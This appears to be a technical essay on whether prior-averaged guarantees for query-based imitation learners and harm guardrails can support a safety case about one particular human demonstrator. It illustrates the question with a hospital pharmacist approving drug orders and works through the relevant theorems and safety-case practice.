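# Whether prior-averaged guarantees can support a safety case about one particular human

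## What the safety case must show, and what the guarantee says

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system (the imitator) learns to act by watching a person (the demonstrator). Usually the imitator trains on the demonstrator's recorded decisions and then works alone. Problems arise when its own actions lead to situations the recordings didn't cover, so some designs keep the demonstrator available for as long as the system runs. In these designs, the imitator acts when it can predict the demonstrator's decision well enough, and otherwise hands the decision to the demonstrator. This handover is called a query, or deferral.

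These designs interest safety researchers because they permit proofs. A typical theorem bounds the chance that the imitator causes a disaster its demonstrator would have avoided. Many such theorems start from a prior, a probability distribution the designer chooses over the people the demonstrator might be. The bound then either holds on average over the prior, or holds for the true person but is looser by an amount that depends on how much weight the prior gives them. A hospital that replaces a staff member with an imitator wants to know the risk when the demonstrator is that particular person, and an average over possible people may or may not be enough to determine that risk.

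### How an imitator with queries works

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents one such design in full. The designer first lists candidate models of the demonstrator, called the model class. Each model gives a probability for every available action in every situation that could arise. Probabilities are necessary because people are not perfectly consistent. For example, a pharmacist may approve a borderline order on Monday and phone the ward about an identical one on Tuesday. The designer then assigns each model a starting weight, with the weights adding up to one. These weights are the prior, and w is the weight given to the true demonstrator.

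Whenever the demonstrator makes a decision, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the decision, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The updated weights are the posterior. If two models start with equal weight, and one gave an approval probability 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, a single approval by the demonstrator leaves the first with three times the weight of the second. The imitator does not update on its own decisions, so once it is running it learns about the demonstrator only through queries.

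To choose an action, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where alpha is a small threshold that the designer picks. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of a query. Suppose the top set holds three models, which put the chance of approving an order at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, and the chance of rejecting it at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. The imitator approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.05 and queries with probability 0.35. If any model in the top set gave approval zero probability, the minimum would be zero and the imitator could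 not approve the order on its own.

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule on a toy problem with about half a million models. The demonstrator is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, and a client who notices that the recommendations no longer match their tastes quits. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried about 487 times per run and no client quit. Only about 12,000 steps in each run call for a recommendation, so the travel agent still handled roughly one request in 25.

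In the toy problem, the true travel agent is one of the half-million models. Realizability is the assumption that the true demonstrator is in the model class and, where there is a prior, has positive weight in it. Cohen and colleagues rely on this assumption throughout and concede that it will fail in many real settings. If it fails, the imitator still updates and still favours the models that have predicted best, but their theorems no longer apply to the actual travel agent.

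### Safety cases in 2026

The justification for running a system is supposed to come from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A theorem alone is not enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965; carmakers, health services and builders of high-rise housing adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to propose them for the most capable AI models, for both company self-regulation and government regulation.

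*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results, operating data or a formal proof. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. For an imitator, the evidence might be a theorem together with records of how the hospital installed the software. If the theorem is a prior-averaged guarantee, the argument from it to the claim can fail even when the proof is correct.

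Assumptions need separate treatment in a safety case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats a claim G that rests on an assumption A as a conditional claim, "G given A", which does not yet support G itself. The paper allows two ways to proceed. A safety case can carry the condition up to its top claim, which then also reads "given A". Or someone can state how confident they are in A and how far G would hold without it, and combine the two into an unconditional judgement. Realizability is such an assumption, so a case that relies on it can't claim unconditional safety without first making those two assessments.

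Developers now write safety cases, or things close to them, for their strongest models. Google DeepMind (2025) described a procedure in which a corporate governance body reviews the case and must approve it before general release. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model gets a supplemental safety case if it reaches a critical capability level, where it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. This case helps the company assess the remaining risk, though it grants that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for documentation earlier, during training, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and doubts that they can easily match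 the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument against specified catastrophes once its models pass certain thresholds, though Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It publishes risk reports and aims to have outsiders review them.

Governments ask for less than this. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The gaps it listed included acceptable-risk thresholds, independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release. The European Commission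 has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when testing may stop, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Choosing a prior is also such a decision. The designer makes it before there is any evidence about the person, and readers can miss it in the notation of a proof.

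Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI justify a release by reporting that testers found nothing wrong with the finished model. Aerospace engineers would not accept that, because they judge an engine safe by the decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. The safety profession uses the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a choice already made. The proofs about imitators answer this objection fairly well, because Cohen and colleagues' imitator never stops learning and their theorems cover the whole time it is in use, which a test before release cannot. But the theorems cover only the algorithm as specified, so the safety case needs separate evidence about software faults, bad drug data and what happens if the pharmacist is off sick when a query comes.

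### One pharmacist and a million drug orders

Suppose a hospital wants an imitator to approve or reject drug orders in place of one particular pharmacist. Those are its two actions, and a query sends the order to the pharmacist. The system will handle one million orders. The designer gives it a class of 1,000 models of how a hospital pharmacist might behave. Some are stricter about drug interactions, for example, and others about doses for patients with weak kidneys. Each model has prior weight 0.001, so w is 0.001 if one of them correctly describes the pharmacist.

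The safety case must show that, over the million decisions, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one lethal approval that this pharmacist would never have made.

"Never" here means not under any circumstances. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. If the pharmacist would never pass an order for the daily dose, an imitator that passes one has caused the event in the claim. But if the pharmacist would pass one such order in a thousand, an approval by the imitator falls outside the claim, however bad the result. The claim covers only the danger that the imitator adds, not the pharmacist's own errors, which are a risk the hospital already runs.

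Like all such figures, 1 in 10,000 is a stipulation. Feakins and colleagues explain that the "risk owner", here the hospital, decides how much residual risk to accept, and that under British regulation the owner is expected to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Few frontier developers give any figure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI, for example, to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. A numerical claim is useful because we can check whether a numerical theorem meets it.

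A total risk limit of 1 in 10,000 is also demanding. Spread evenly over a million decisions, it allows a risk of about one in ten billion for each. To show by testing alone that the total risk is within the limit, at the usual 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 30,000 complete trials of a million orders each, with no failures. Nobody will run that many trials, which is why a proof is attractive.

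### Four forms of guarantee

Let the risk R(d) be the chance that, when the imitator stands in for demonstrator d over the million orders, it makes at least one lethal approval that d would never have made. The demonstrator's choices vary randomly from day to day, and the algorithm acts and queries with certain probabilities. The stream of orders is also random, in the same way for every form of guarantee. But d is one fixed person. The hospital's claim is that R(this pharmacist) is below 1/10,000.

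A theorem can bound R in four ways. In the table, w(d) is the prior weight of d, ε is a risk limit, δ is a small share of the prior, and c is a number that does not depend on d.

| Form | What the theorem establishes | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the prior | The sum of w(d) × R(d) over the class is at most ε | The person, the person's choices, the algorithm's draws | The class and the prior |
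| Most of the prior's mass | Models with R(d) ≤ ε hold at least 1 − δ of the prior weight | The person; within each R(d), the choices and the draws | The class and the prior |
| Weight-priced | R(d) ≤ c / w(d) for every d in the class | The person's choices, the algorithm's draws | The person, the class and the prior |
| Worst-case | R(d) ≤ ε for every d in the class | The person's choices, the algorithm's draws | The person and the class |

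The theorem limits the mean risk over the prior. This is the failure rate over many repetitions of a procedure in which someone draws one of the 1,000 models at random and the imitator then works for a person who behaves that way. Suppose the imitator is harmless with 999 of the models but has a 1 in 20 chance of a lethal approval with the last. The mean risk is 1 in 20,000, half of what the hospital allows. But if the pharmacist behaves like the last model, the hospital's risk is 1 in 20, even though the theorem is still true. The theorem would be useful to a vendor supplying a thousand hospitals whose pharmacists really were spread like the prior, because the vendor is concerned with the total number of failures, whereas the hospital needs to know the risk with the one pharmacist it has already hired.

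A bound for most of the prior's mass looks closer to the claim, since it puts the risk below the hospital's own limit of 1 in 10,000 for at least 999 of the 1,000 models. With the remaining model, the risk may be anything up to certainty. The 99.9% can be read as the probability that this pharmacist is one of the safe ones if the hospital picked its pharmacist by a process that the prior describes. Otherwise, that reading needs a further argument that the designer's belief about an unknown person can substitute for a fact about how that person was chosen.

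Some guarantees apply to a fixed person, with a bound that depends on the prior weight of that person's model. Cohen and colleagues' theorems are of this type. One of them limits the chance that the true demonstrator's model ever drops out of the top set to alpha divided by w, the model's prior weight. The hospital can substitute its own pharmacist for d and get a bound, but halving the prior weight doubles that bound. When all 1,000 models have equal weight, they all get the same bound, so the guarantee resembles a worst-case one. It still depends on the prior, because if the designer adds another thousand models and shares the weight out equally again, w halves and the bound on the risk doubles, even though nothing about the pharmacist has changed.

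A worst-case guarantee does not change when the weights do. It is also very easy to get on its own, because an imitator that queries on every order approves nothing itself, so R(d) is zero for everyone. But such an imitator only forwards the hospital's orders to the pharmacist, so a worst-case bound is useful only alongside a second result that limits the number of queries.

The safety case's claim is about one person, and only the worst-case form of the guarantee and the form that divides by the prior weight w apply to one person. An assessor can turn a mean into a bound on one pharmacist by dividing it by w, which here multiplies the figure by a thousand. All four forms cover only the models in the class. If a pharmacist's habits match none of the 1,000 models, no guarantee applies, so even the worst-case bound enters the safety case as one of Herd and colleagues' conditional claims.

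Summaries in English tend not to distinguish between the forms of guarantee. "With probability at least 99.9%, the risk is below 1 in 10,000" could equally well summarize a theorem about 999 out of 1,000 possible pharmacists or one about a single pharmacist and 99.9% of the runs of a randomized training procedure. An assessor has to check the formula to see what the probability or expectation is taken over. In Cohen and colleagues' theorems, it is taken over the events that one fixed demonstrator, the imitator and the environment produce together, and the prior enters the bound only through w.

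## Converting an average over possible people into a bound for one person

Suppose an assessor checks the formula and finds that the vendor's theorem bounds the mean of R(d) over the prior by e. The hospital can then use simple arithmetic to get an upper limit on the risk with its own pharmacist, and another on how many of the 1,000 models can be dangerous.

### Two conversions

The mean is a sum with one term, w(d) × R(d), for each model d in the class. Weights and risks are never negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For the true demonstrator, this means that w × R is at most e, and therefore

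R(true demonstrator) ≤ e / w.

The other conversion uses Markov's inequality, which limits how much weight can be on values far above the average. If the models with risk above some level r have combined weight W, they contribute more than r × W to the mean. The mean is at most e, so W is less than e / r.

Suppose the vendor proves a mean risk of 1 in a million. The pharmacist's model has weight 0.001, so the risk with this pharmacist is at most 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the hospital's target of 1 in 10,000. By Markov's inequality, models that miss the target hold less than 1% of the prior weight, so there are at most nine of them. The hospital knows that at least 991 of the 1,000 possible pharmacists would be safe enough, but it doesn't know whether its own pharmacist is one of them. To guarantee the target for every model using the bound based on prior weight, the vendor would have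 to prove a mean risk of 1 in 10 million.

Without more information, e / w is the tightest possible bound, because all the risk may be concentrated in the pharmacist's model. If that model has a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the others have none, the mean is exactly 1 in a million, and the pharmacist's risk equals e / w. The vendor's theorem would also hold if nine models each had a risk of 1 in 9,000 and the rest had none, or if all 1,000 each had a risk of 1 in a million.

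The opposite conversion needs no further assumptions, because a bound that holds for every model also holds on average over models. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes this for bounds on lost reward.

A real algorithm can concentrate its risk on one model, because an algorithm that relies on a prior tends to do worst where the prior gives little weight. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, quantified this effect for a popular method of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the posterior and takes the option that is best under that model. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not always taking the best option. With two options and two models, Liu and Li proved that if the true model has prior weight p of one half or less, some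 problems cause a regret of at least a constant times √(T/p) over T steps. Lowering p from 1/2 to 1/1,000 raises this lower bound about 22-fold. They also divided an earlier bound on the average regret by p, as in the first conversion, and got the same expression apart from an extra logarithmic factor. In this case, then, division gives a fairly accurate estimate of the worst-case regret when the true model has low prior weight.

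Liu and Li also point out that average regret falls to zero if the prior puts all its weight on a single model. A designer can therefore get an excellent average just by choosing a very confident prior, even if the risk to the actual person stays the same.

### Kosoy's theorem on delegation

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a prior-averaged guarantee for a system that can ask a human for help, then used division to convert it into a bound for a single case. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience which actions bring reward. Most proofs about such systems assume that every mistake is recoverable, but Kosoy allows traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward the system can get. For example, one button might give reward forever while another ends all reward, and the system doesn't know which is which. No algorithm can safely find out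 on its own, because pressing the wrong button even once ends all reward permanently.

Kosoy's system can therefore delegate any step to a human demonstrator, whom the paper calls the advisor. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is "sane", meaning that they never take an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state they have more than some fixed probability p of taking an action that is best in the long run. This requires little skill, since someone who picks actions at random is sane wherever there are no traps. Delegating every step may therefore earn very little reward, whereas in the hospital, sending every order to the pharmacist brings R(d) down to zero. But the safety standard is higher than in the hospital, where the claim sets aside the pharmacist's own errors, because Kosoy's theorem requires that the demonstrator make no irreversible errors.

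The system starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each pairing a model of the environment with a model of the demonstrator. Every T steps, it draws a hypothesis from the posterior and adopts the plan that is best if that hypothesis is true. Before each action, the system delegates if any remaining hypothesis gives the demonstrator zero probability of taking that action. It discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. As long as the true hypothesis survives, when the system acts alone, it takes only actions the real demonstrator might have taken, so it avoids traps.

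Delegations eventually become rare because the system learns from each one. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the demonstrator might do, so each answer provides at least a certain amount of information, roughly proportional to ηp. The system's total uncertainty starts at ln N, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 hypotheses, so the average number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηp).

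Kosoy's main theorem bounds the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, averaged over all N hypotheses:

mean regret ≤ C × [ ηN + b/T + √((1−γ) T ln N / η) + (1−γ) T ln N (1/p + A) / η² ]

Here A is the number of actions, b reflects the average loss from a recoverable mistake, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, so the system effectively plans over about 1/(1−γ) steps. The first term covers the chance of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers the lasting effects of following a wrong plan for an interval, the third covers the reward lost within intervals while the system is still learning, and the last covers the loss from delegating. A companion inequality, also averaged over the hypotheses, bounds the chance that the system delegates more than K times.

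Each hypothesis is a pair, so the bound depends on the weight of the true pair. If the hospital combined its 1,000 models of the pharmacist with 50 models of how patients respond to drugs, it would have 50,000 hypotheses. The true pair would then have weight 1/50,000, and the bound would be 50,000 times the mean.

Kosoy remarks that the theorem "trivially implies" a worst-case bound at the cost of another factor of N. This is the first conversion with w equal to 1/N. A corollary applies it and picks good values for η and T. For a planning horizon that is long enough, the regret under any particular hypothesis is then below

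C × N^1.5 × [ (1−γ) (ln N) (1/p + A) (b + 1) ]^¼.

With the same choices, the mean bound grows only as N^0.5. For 1,000 hypotheses and a horizon of a million steps, N^0.5 × (1−γ)^¼ is about 1, and N^1.5 × (1−γ)^¼ is about 1,000. Regret can't exceed 1, so neither bound is informative at this scale unless C is small. A longer horizon helps little, because the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of 1−γ. Offsetting the factor of 1,000 between the mean bound and the bound for one hypothesis would require a horizon a trillion times longer. Kosoy's theorem shows that learning with traps is possible in principle when a sane human is available, but it doesn't give the hospital a figure for its safety case.

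### A harm bound for a fixed truth

A bound for one person can also be obtained without dividing. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds directly for a fixed but unknown truth. The bounds are for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail uses a class of theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. One of these theories is true and has positive prior weight. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, so in the hospital example the theories could be the 1,000 models, and harm could be a lethal approval that the pharmacist would never have made.

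The first bound assumes that the data are i.i.d., meaning that every observation comes independently from the same distribution. The posterior weight of the true theory then tends to 1, so it eventually outweighs every other theory for good. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it gives and picks the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the most weight, the guardrail can pick a false theory only if that theory gives a higher probability of harm, so the chosen theory never understates the true probability of harm.

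The theorem doesn't establish when that point comes, and the hospital needs protection from the first order. The i.i.d. assumption would also fail in the hospital. The imitator queries the pharmacist mainly on orders where its leading models disagree, and those orders change as it learns, so the pharmacist's answers don't all come from the same distribution.

The second set of bounds drops the assumption. It relies on the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w, or 1,000 for the pharmacist. When the data come from the true theory, this number doesn't rise on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit. If the price had a better than 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching ten times its starting level, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level and make money on average. In general,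 the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below q times its prior weight is at most q. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however the data arise, as long as the true theory describes them.

This leads to two bounds on harm. In the weaker one, the guardrail takes the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability and divides it by q × w. With q at 1 in 10,000 and w at 0.001, this multiplies the product by 10 million, so the result will often be above 1 and useless to the hospital. The stronger bound uses the top set from Cohen and colleagues' imitator, where the chance that the true theory ever drops out of the set is at most alpha / w. As long as the true theory stays in, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one. For the hospital's target, alpha would have to be below 1 in 10 million. The prior weight still matters, because a smaller w requires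 a smaller alpha, which lets more theories into the top set, and any one of them can block an action.

Ville's inequality also improves on division for part of Kosoy's theorem. Kosoy's system can enter a trap only if it discards the true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses and η at 1 in 10 million, Kosoy's argument puts the mean chance of this at about 1 in 10,000, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 1 in 10 for a particular hypothesis. Ville's inequality gives 1 in 10,000 for each hypothesis. It still applies when the system discards false hypotheses, because that only raises the weight of the true one. An assessor who receives a bound on a mean should therefore ask the vendor whether the proof can start from a fixed person before dividing by w, which could lead the assessor to reject a system that is safe enough.

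Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game played on a machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, about as many as there are members of the pharmacist's class, and each has equal prior weight. A game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if a single payout exceeds a set level, which makes the machine explode. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

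With alpha close to 1, the guardrail based on the top set rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With alpha close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the harm probability over the posterior. Results also depended on the highest risk allowed per action. Even a guardrail that knew the true list often let the machine explode when it allowed a 10% risk at each step, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

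The researchers also checked how often the top set's highest harm probability was at least as high as the true one. The theorem guarantees a share of at least 1 − 1,024 × alpha, which falls to zero once alpha reaches about 0.001. In practice, the share was well above the guaranteed minimum at larger values of alpha. But this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large alpha usually led to an underestimate.

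This experiment is also limited as evidence about one person, because each game draws a new hidden list at random, with the same probabilities as the guardrail's prior. The reported explosion rates are therefore means over the prior, and with about ten games per list they can't be used to identify a list on which the guardrail does badly.

The guarantee for a more recent design again relies on an average. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that training produces a predictor that would cause more than a set level of harm even behind a guardrail. They judge harm by the posterior, and state that their safety result is relative to it, not to the ground truth. The posterior probability of harm is an average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their current posterior weights. If the true hypothesis has weight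 v, the probability of harm under it could be up to 1/v times that average, so the assessor has to divide again, this time by a posterior weight.

### From almost every model to this one

The i.i.d. bound depends on the posterior settling on the true theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues take this from Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem, which is a statement about an average over the prior. If the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the data are drawn i.i.d. from the truth, and no two models make identical predictions, then with probability 1 the posterior concentrates around the truth as the data accumulate. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof.

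To apply this to a fixed truth, let F(d) be the probability that the posterior fails to settle on d when d is the truth. Doob's theorem implies that the mean of F over the prior is exactly zero. Since F is never negative, it must be zero for every model, except perhaps for a set of models whose total prior weight is zero. A model with positive weight w can't be in that set, so F is zero for that particular model, not just for almost every model drawn from the prior. This is the first conversion with e equal to zero, where e/w is zero however small w is.

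The step needs w to be above zero, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues require a countable class, one whose members can be put in a numbered list. At most 1,000 models can have a weight of 0.001 or more, at most a million can have a weight of one millionth or more, and so on. Listing the models in that order eventually reaches every model with positive weight. If the class is too large to list, some of its members must have weight zero, whatever prior the designer picks.

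Such classes are very common. Suppose the only unknown is the pharmacist's chance of approving a certain borderline order, which could be any number between 0 and 1. If the designer spreads the prior evenly over that range, each value has weight zero. Computing e / w for the true value then means dividing by zero, so the hospital learns nothing about this pharmacist even if the mean risk is zero.

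Doob's theorem still holds in such a class, so the posterior settles on the true value unless that value belongs to a set to which the prior gives zero weight. How reassuring this is depends on the prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a prior that puts all its weight on the value 0. Every other number then belongs to the exceptional set, so the theorem holds but guarantees nothing about those numbers. Miller replies that this is a poorly chosen prior. If a model has finitely many unknown numbers and the prior spreads some weight over every part of their range, the exceptional set has zero volume. But Miller grants that even then one can't say for any given value whether the posterior will settle on it, and this includes the value that describes the hospital's pharmacist.

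Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, accepted Doob's result as completely satisfactory when a random mechanism with known probabilities selects the truth. When the truth is fixed but unknown and the prior is chosen merely for convenience, Freedman thought it important to know exactly where Bayesian estimation fails. Later sections take up the philosophical dispute over whether a designer's honest belief can replace such a mechanism.

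### When the posterior settles on the wrong answer

Freedman later showed that the exceptions can matter a great deal. If each observation has only finitely many possible values, as with a coin or a die, the posterior converges to the true distribution whenever the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many possible values, that condition is not enough. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes one of Freedman's examples, in which the data are whole numbers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of that distribution, yet as the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

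Freedman proved that a suitable prior can lead the posterior to any wrong distribution. A finite amount of data covers only finitely many of the possible values, and the prior has to fill in the rest. If the prior has a strong enough bias about the rare values, that bias outweighs the data. This would be a concern for a model of the pharmacist that covered an unlimited variety of orders, because lethal orders are among the rarest.

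In a topological sense of "most", most pairs of a prior and a truth fail in this way. According to Diaconis and Freedman, statisticians usually objected that nobody would ever use such a prior. They replied with a prior of a kind that a practising Bayesian had proposed for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. For some shapes with three peaks, the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values on either side of the true centre, with about equal probability. An ordinary mean or median would have found the centre. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, had already shown that a well-behaved prior can fail after someone mixes in extra weight on a single distribution, as a designer might do to favour a preferred model.

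Later work has made the problem look more manageable. In the 1960s, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that rules out failures like the geometric one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts the data than the truth does, on average. The prior must give positive weight to the models within any positive divergence of the truth, however small. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) concludes that Freedman's result shows only that Doob's theorem lacks a condition of this sort. In *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, Bariletto and Walker (2025) studied a stricter kind of convergence, in which the posterior must also get the detailed shape of the distribution right. They know of only one example that meets Schwartz's condition and still fails to converge in this sense, and they argue that such failures require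 a prior built with precise knowledge of the truth. So for i.i.d. data, a designer who checks the condition has little reason to fear that the posterior will settle far from the pharmacist.

Settling close to the pharmacist may still not be enough for the hospital. In a continuous class, the prior gives positive weight to a neighbourhood of the true model, and dividing e by that weight limits the average risk among the models in the neighbourhood. To apply that limit to the pharmacist, the assessor must assume that similar models have similar risks. This assumption fails because the hospital's claim includes the word "never". A pharmacist who would never approve methotrexate for daily use is extremely close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a model that would approve one such order in a million. But such approvals count as failures only when the real pharmacist is the demonstrator. If the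 imitator acted on the one-in-a-million model for 1,000 such orders, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving at least one, which is ten times the hospital's limit.

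## What one proven imitator guarantees about its own demonstrator

An imitator that acts on the best-fitting model can therefore miss the hospital's target even after it has learned almost perfectly. Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this problem by taking each action on its own with only the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. A model that predicts approval of daily methotrexate once in a million orders does no harm as long as the pharmacist's true model, which predicts no approvals, stays in the top set.

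### One drug order, step by step

Let alpha be 1 in 10 million. On the first day, each of the 1,000 models has weight 0.001 and is in the top set, so the imitator can act alone only where all 1,000 broadly agree.

Suppose three models still matter after some months. Model A holds 98% of the weight and model B holds nearly all the rest. Model C, which describes the real pharmacist, has only 0.001%, because the pharmacist's answers so far happened to look more like A's. That weight is still 100 times alpha, so C is in the top set.

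A doctor now mistakenly orders methotrexate for daily use. Model A gives approval a probability of one in a million, B gives it 0.2 and C gives it zero. The lowest of these is zero, so the imitator can't approve the order. The probabilities of rejection are 0.999999, 0.8 and 1, so the imitator rejects the order with probability 0.8 and queries the pharmacist with the remaining probability of 0.2. If it queries, the pharmacist rejects the order, and the update cuts B's weight from about 2% to 1.6%. If the imitator rejects the order, the weights don't change.

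The patient is safe here even though the true model has far less weight than the other two. An imitator that followed the leading model would approve such an order one time in a million. If it averaged the three models by weight, B would raise that rate to about one in 250.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already applied this kind of caution to models of the world. Their reinforcement learning agent collects its most probable world-models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%. It then follows the plan whose worst case across those models is best, and sometimes defers to a human or a trusted program. The imitator instead considers the worst case across models of a person, and its top set includes much less probable models. With alpha at 1 in 10 million, a model with a weight of 1 in 10 million can still block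 an action.

### Three theorems about a fixed demonstrator

Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues is the limit of α/w on the chance that the true model ever drops out of the top set. Theorem 1 limits querying. Let θ be the probability of a query at a given step and A the number of actions, which is two for the pharmacist. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ S, where S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum of the cubes is finite, so the query probability θ must tend towards zero, but the imitator may keep querying forever. For example, if θ were one over the square root of the number of orders so far, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million orders and would never stop querying.

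Theorem 5 covers bad events of any kind, including those that build up over many decisions. Let p be the probability of such an event over T steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. Let x be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set. The proof shows that

x ≤ p × exp(c / x^⅓), where c = (T² × S)^⅓.

Cohen and colleagues solve this for x to get an explicit limit. As p shrinks towards zero, so does the limit, but extremely slowly. The theorem also requires fairness, meaning that the demonstrator and the environment must not react to who made the earlier decisions.

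The guarantees in all three theorems get weaker as the prior weight w shrinks. If another pharmacist's model had half the prior weight, the designer would have to halve alpha to give that pharmacist the same protection. Halving alpha would multiply the limit on querying by eight, because the limit scales with 1/α³, and the lower weight would roughly double it again, making it about 16 times higher. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on the fourth power of 1/w a weakness of their approach, and they don't know whether a better result is possible. The designer also has to choose alpha without knowing w, which can only be estimated.

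### Why the true model seldom drops out

Let v be the current posterior weight of the true model. Theorem 2, like the guardrail's bounds, follows from Ville's inequality, which applies here because 1/v doesn't rise on average.

Suppose there are two models with equal weight, so 1/v is 2. The true model assigns probability 0.9 to the pharmacist approving an order, and the other model assigns 0.3. If the pharmacist approves, the true model's weight rises to 0.75 and 1/v falls to 1.33. If the pharmacist rejects, the weight falls to 0.125 and 1/v rises to 8. But the pharmacist approves with probability 0.9, so the expected value of 1/v after the decision is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8, which is still 2.

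The same cancellation happens with any number of models. Let d(a) be the true model's probability for decision a, and let m(a) be the average probability over all the models, weighted by the posterior. After decision a, 1/v becomes m(a) / (v × d(a)). The pharmacist makes that decision with probability d(a), so d(a) cancels out of the expected value, leaving the sum of m(a) over the decisions the pharmacist might make, divided by v. That sum is at most 1, so the expected value is at most the old 1/v. It is lower if other models give some probability to decisions the pharmacist would never make. When the imitator acts alone, 1/v doesn't change.

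By Ville's inequality, the probability that 1/v ever reaches 1/α is then at most α/w. Until that happens, v is greater than α, and the true model must be in the top set because the combined weight of the models from the heaviest down to it is at most 1.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the inequality to Jean Ville's work of 1939 and describes it as "quite tight" in practice, so a vendor can't expect to improve α/w much by refining this step of the proof. Jumps like the one from 2 to 8 do make the inequality somewhat loose, because they may carry 1/v well past the critical level.

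Statisticians use the same argument to estimate fixed quantities. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) draw balls one at a time from an urn and keep a set of plausible totals for each colour. A value stays in the set as long as its prior weight divided by its posterior weight is below a limit. With a limit of 20, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the sequence of draws. This holds for any prior that gives every possible value some weight. In their simulations, a prior that put almost no weight on the truth made the set wider but still reliable.

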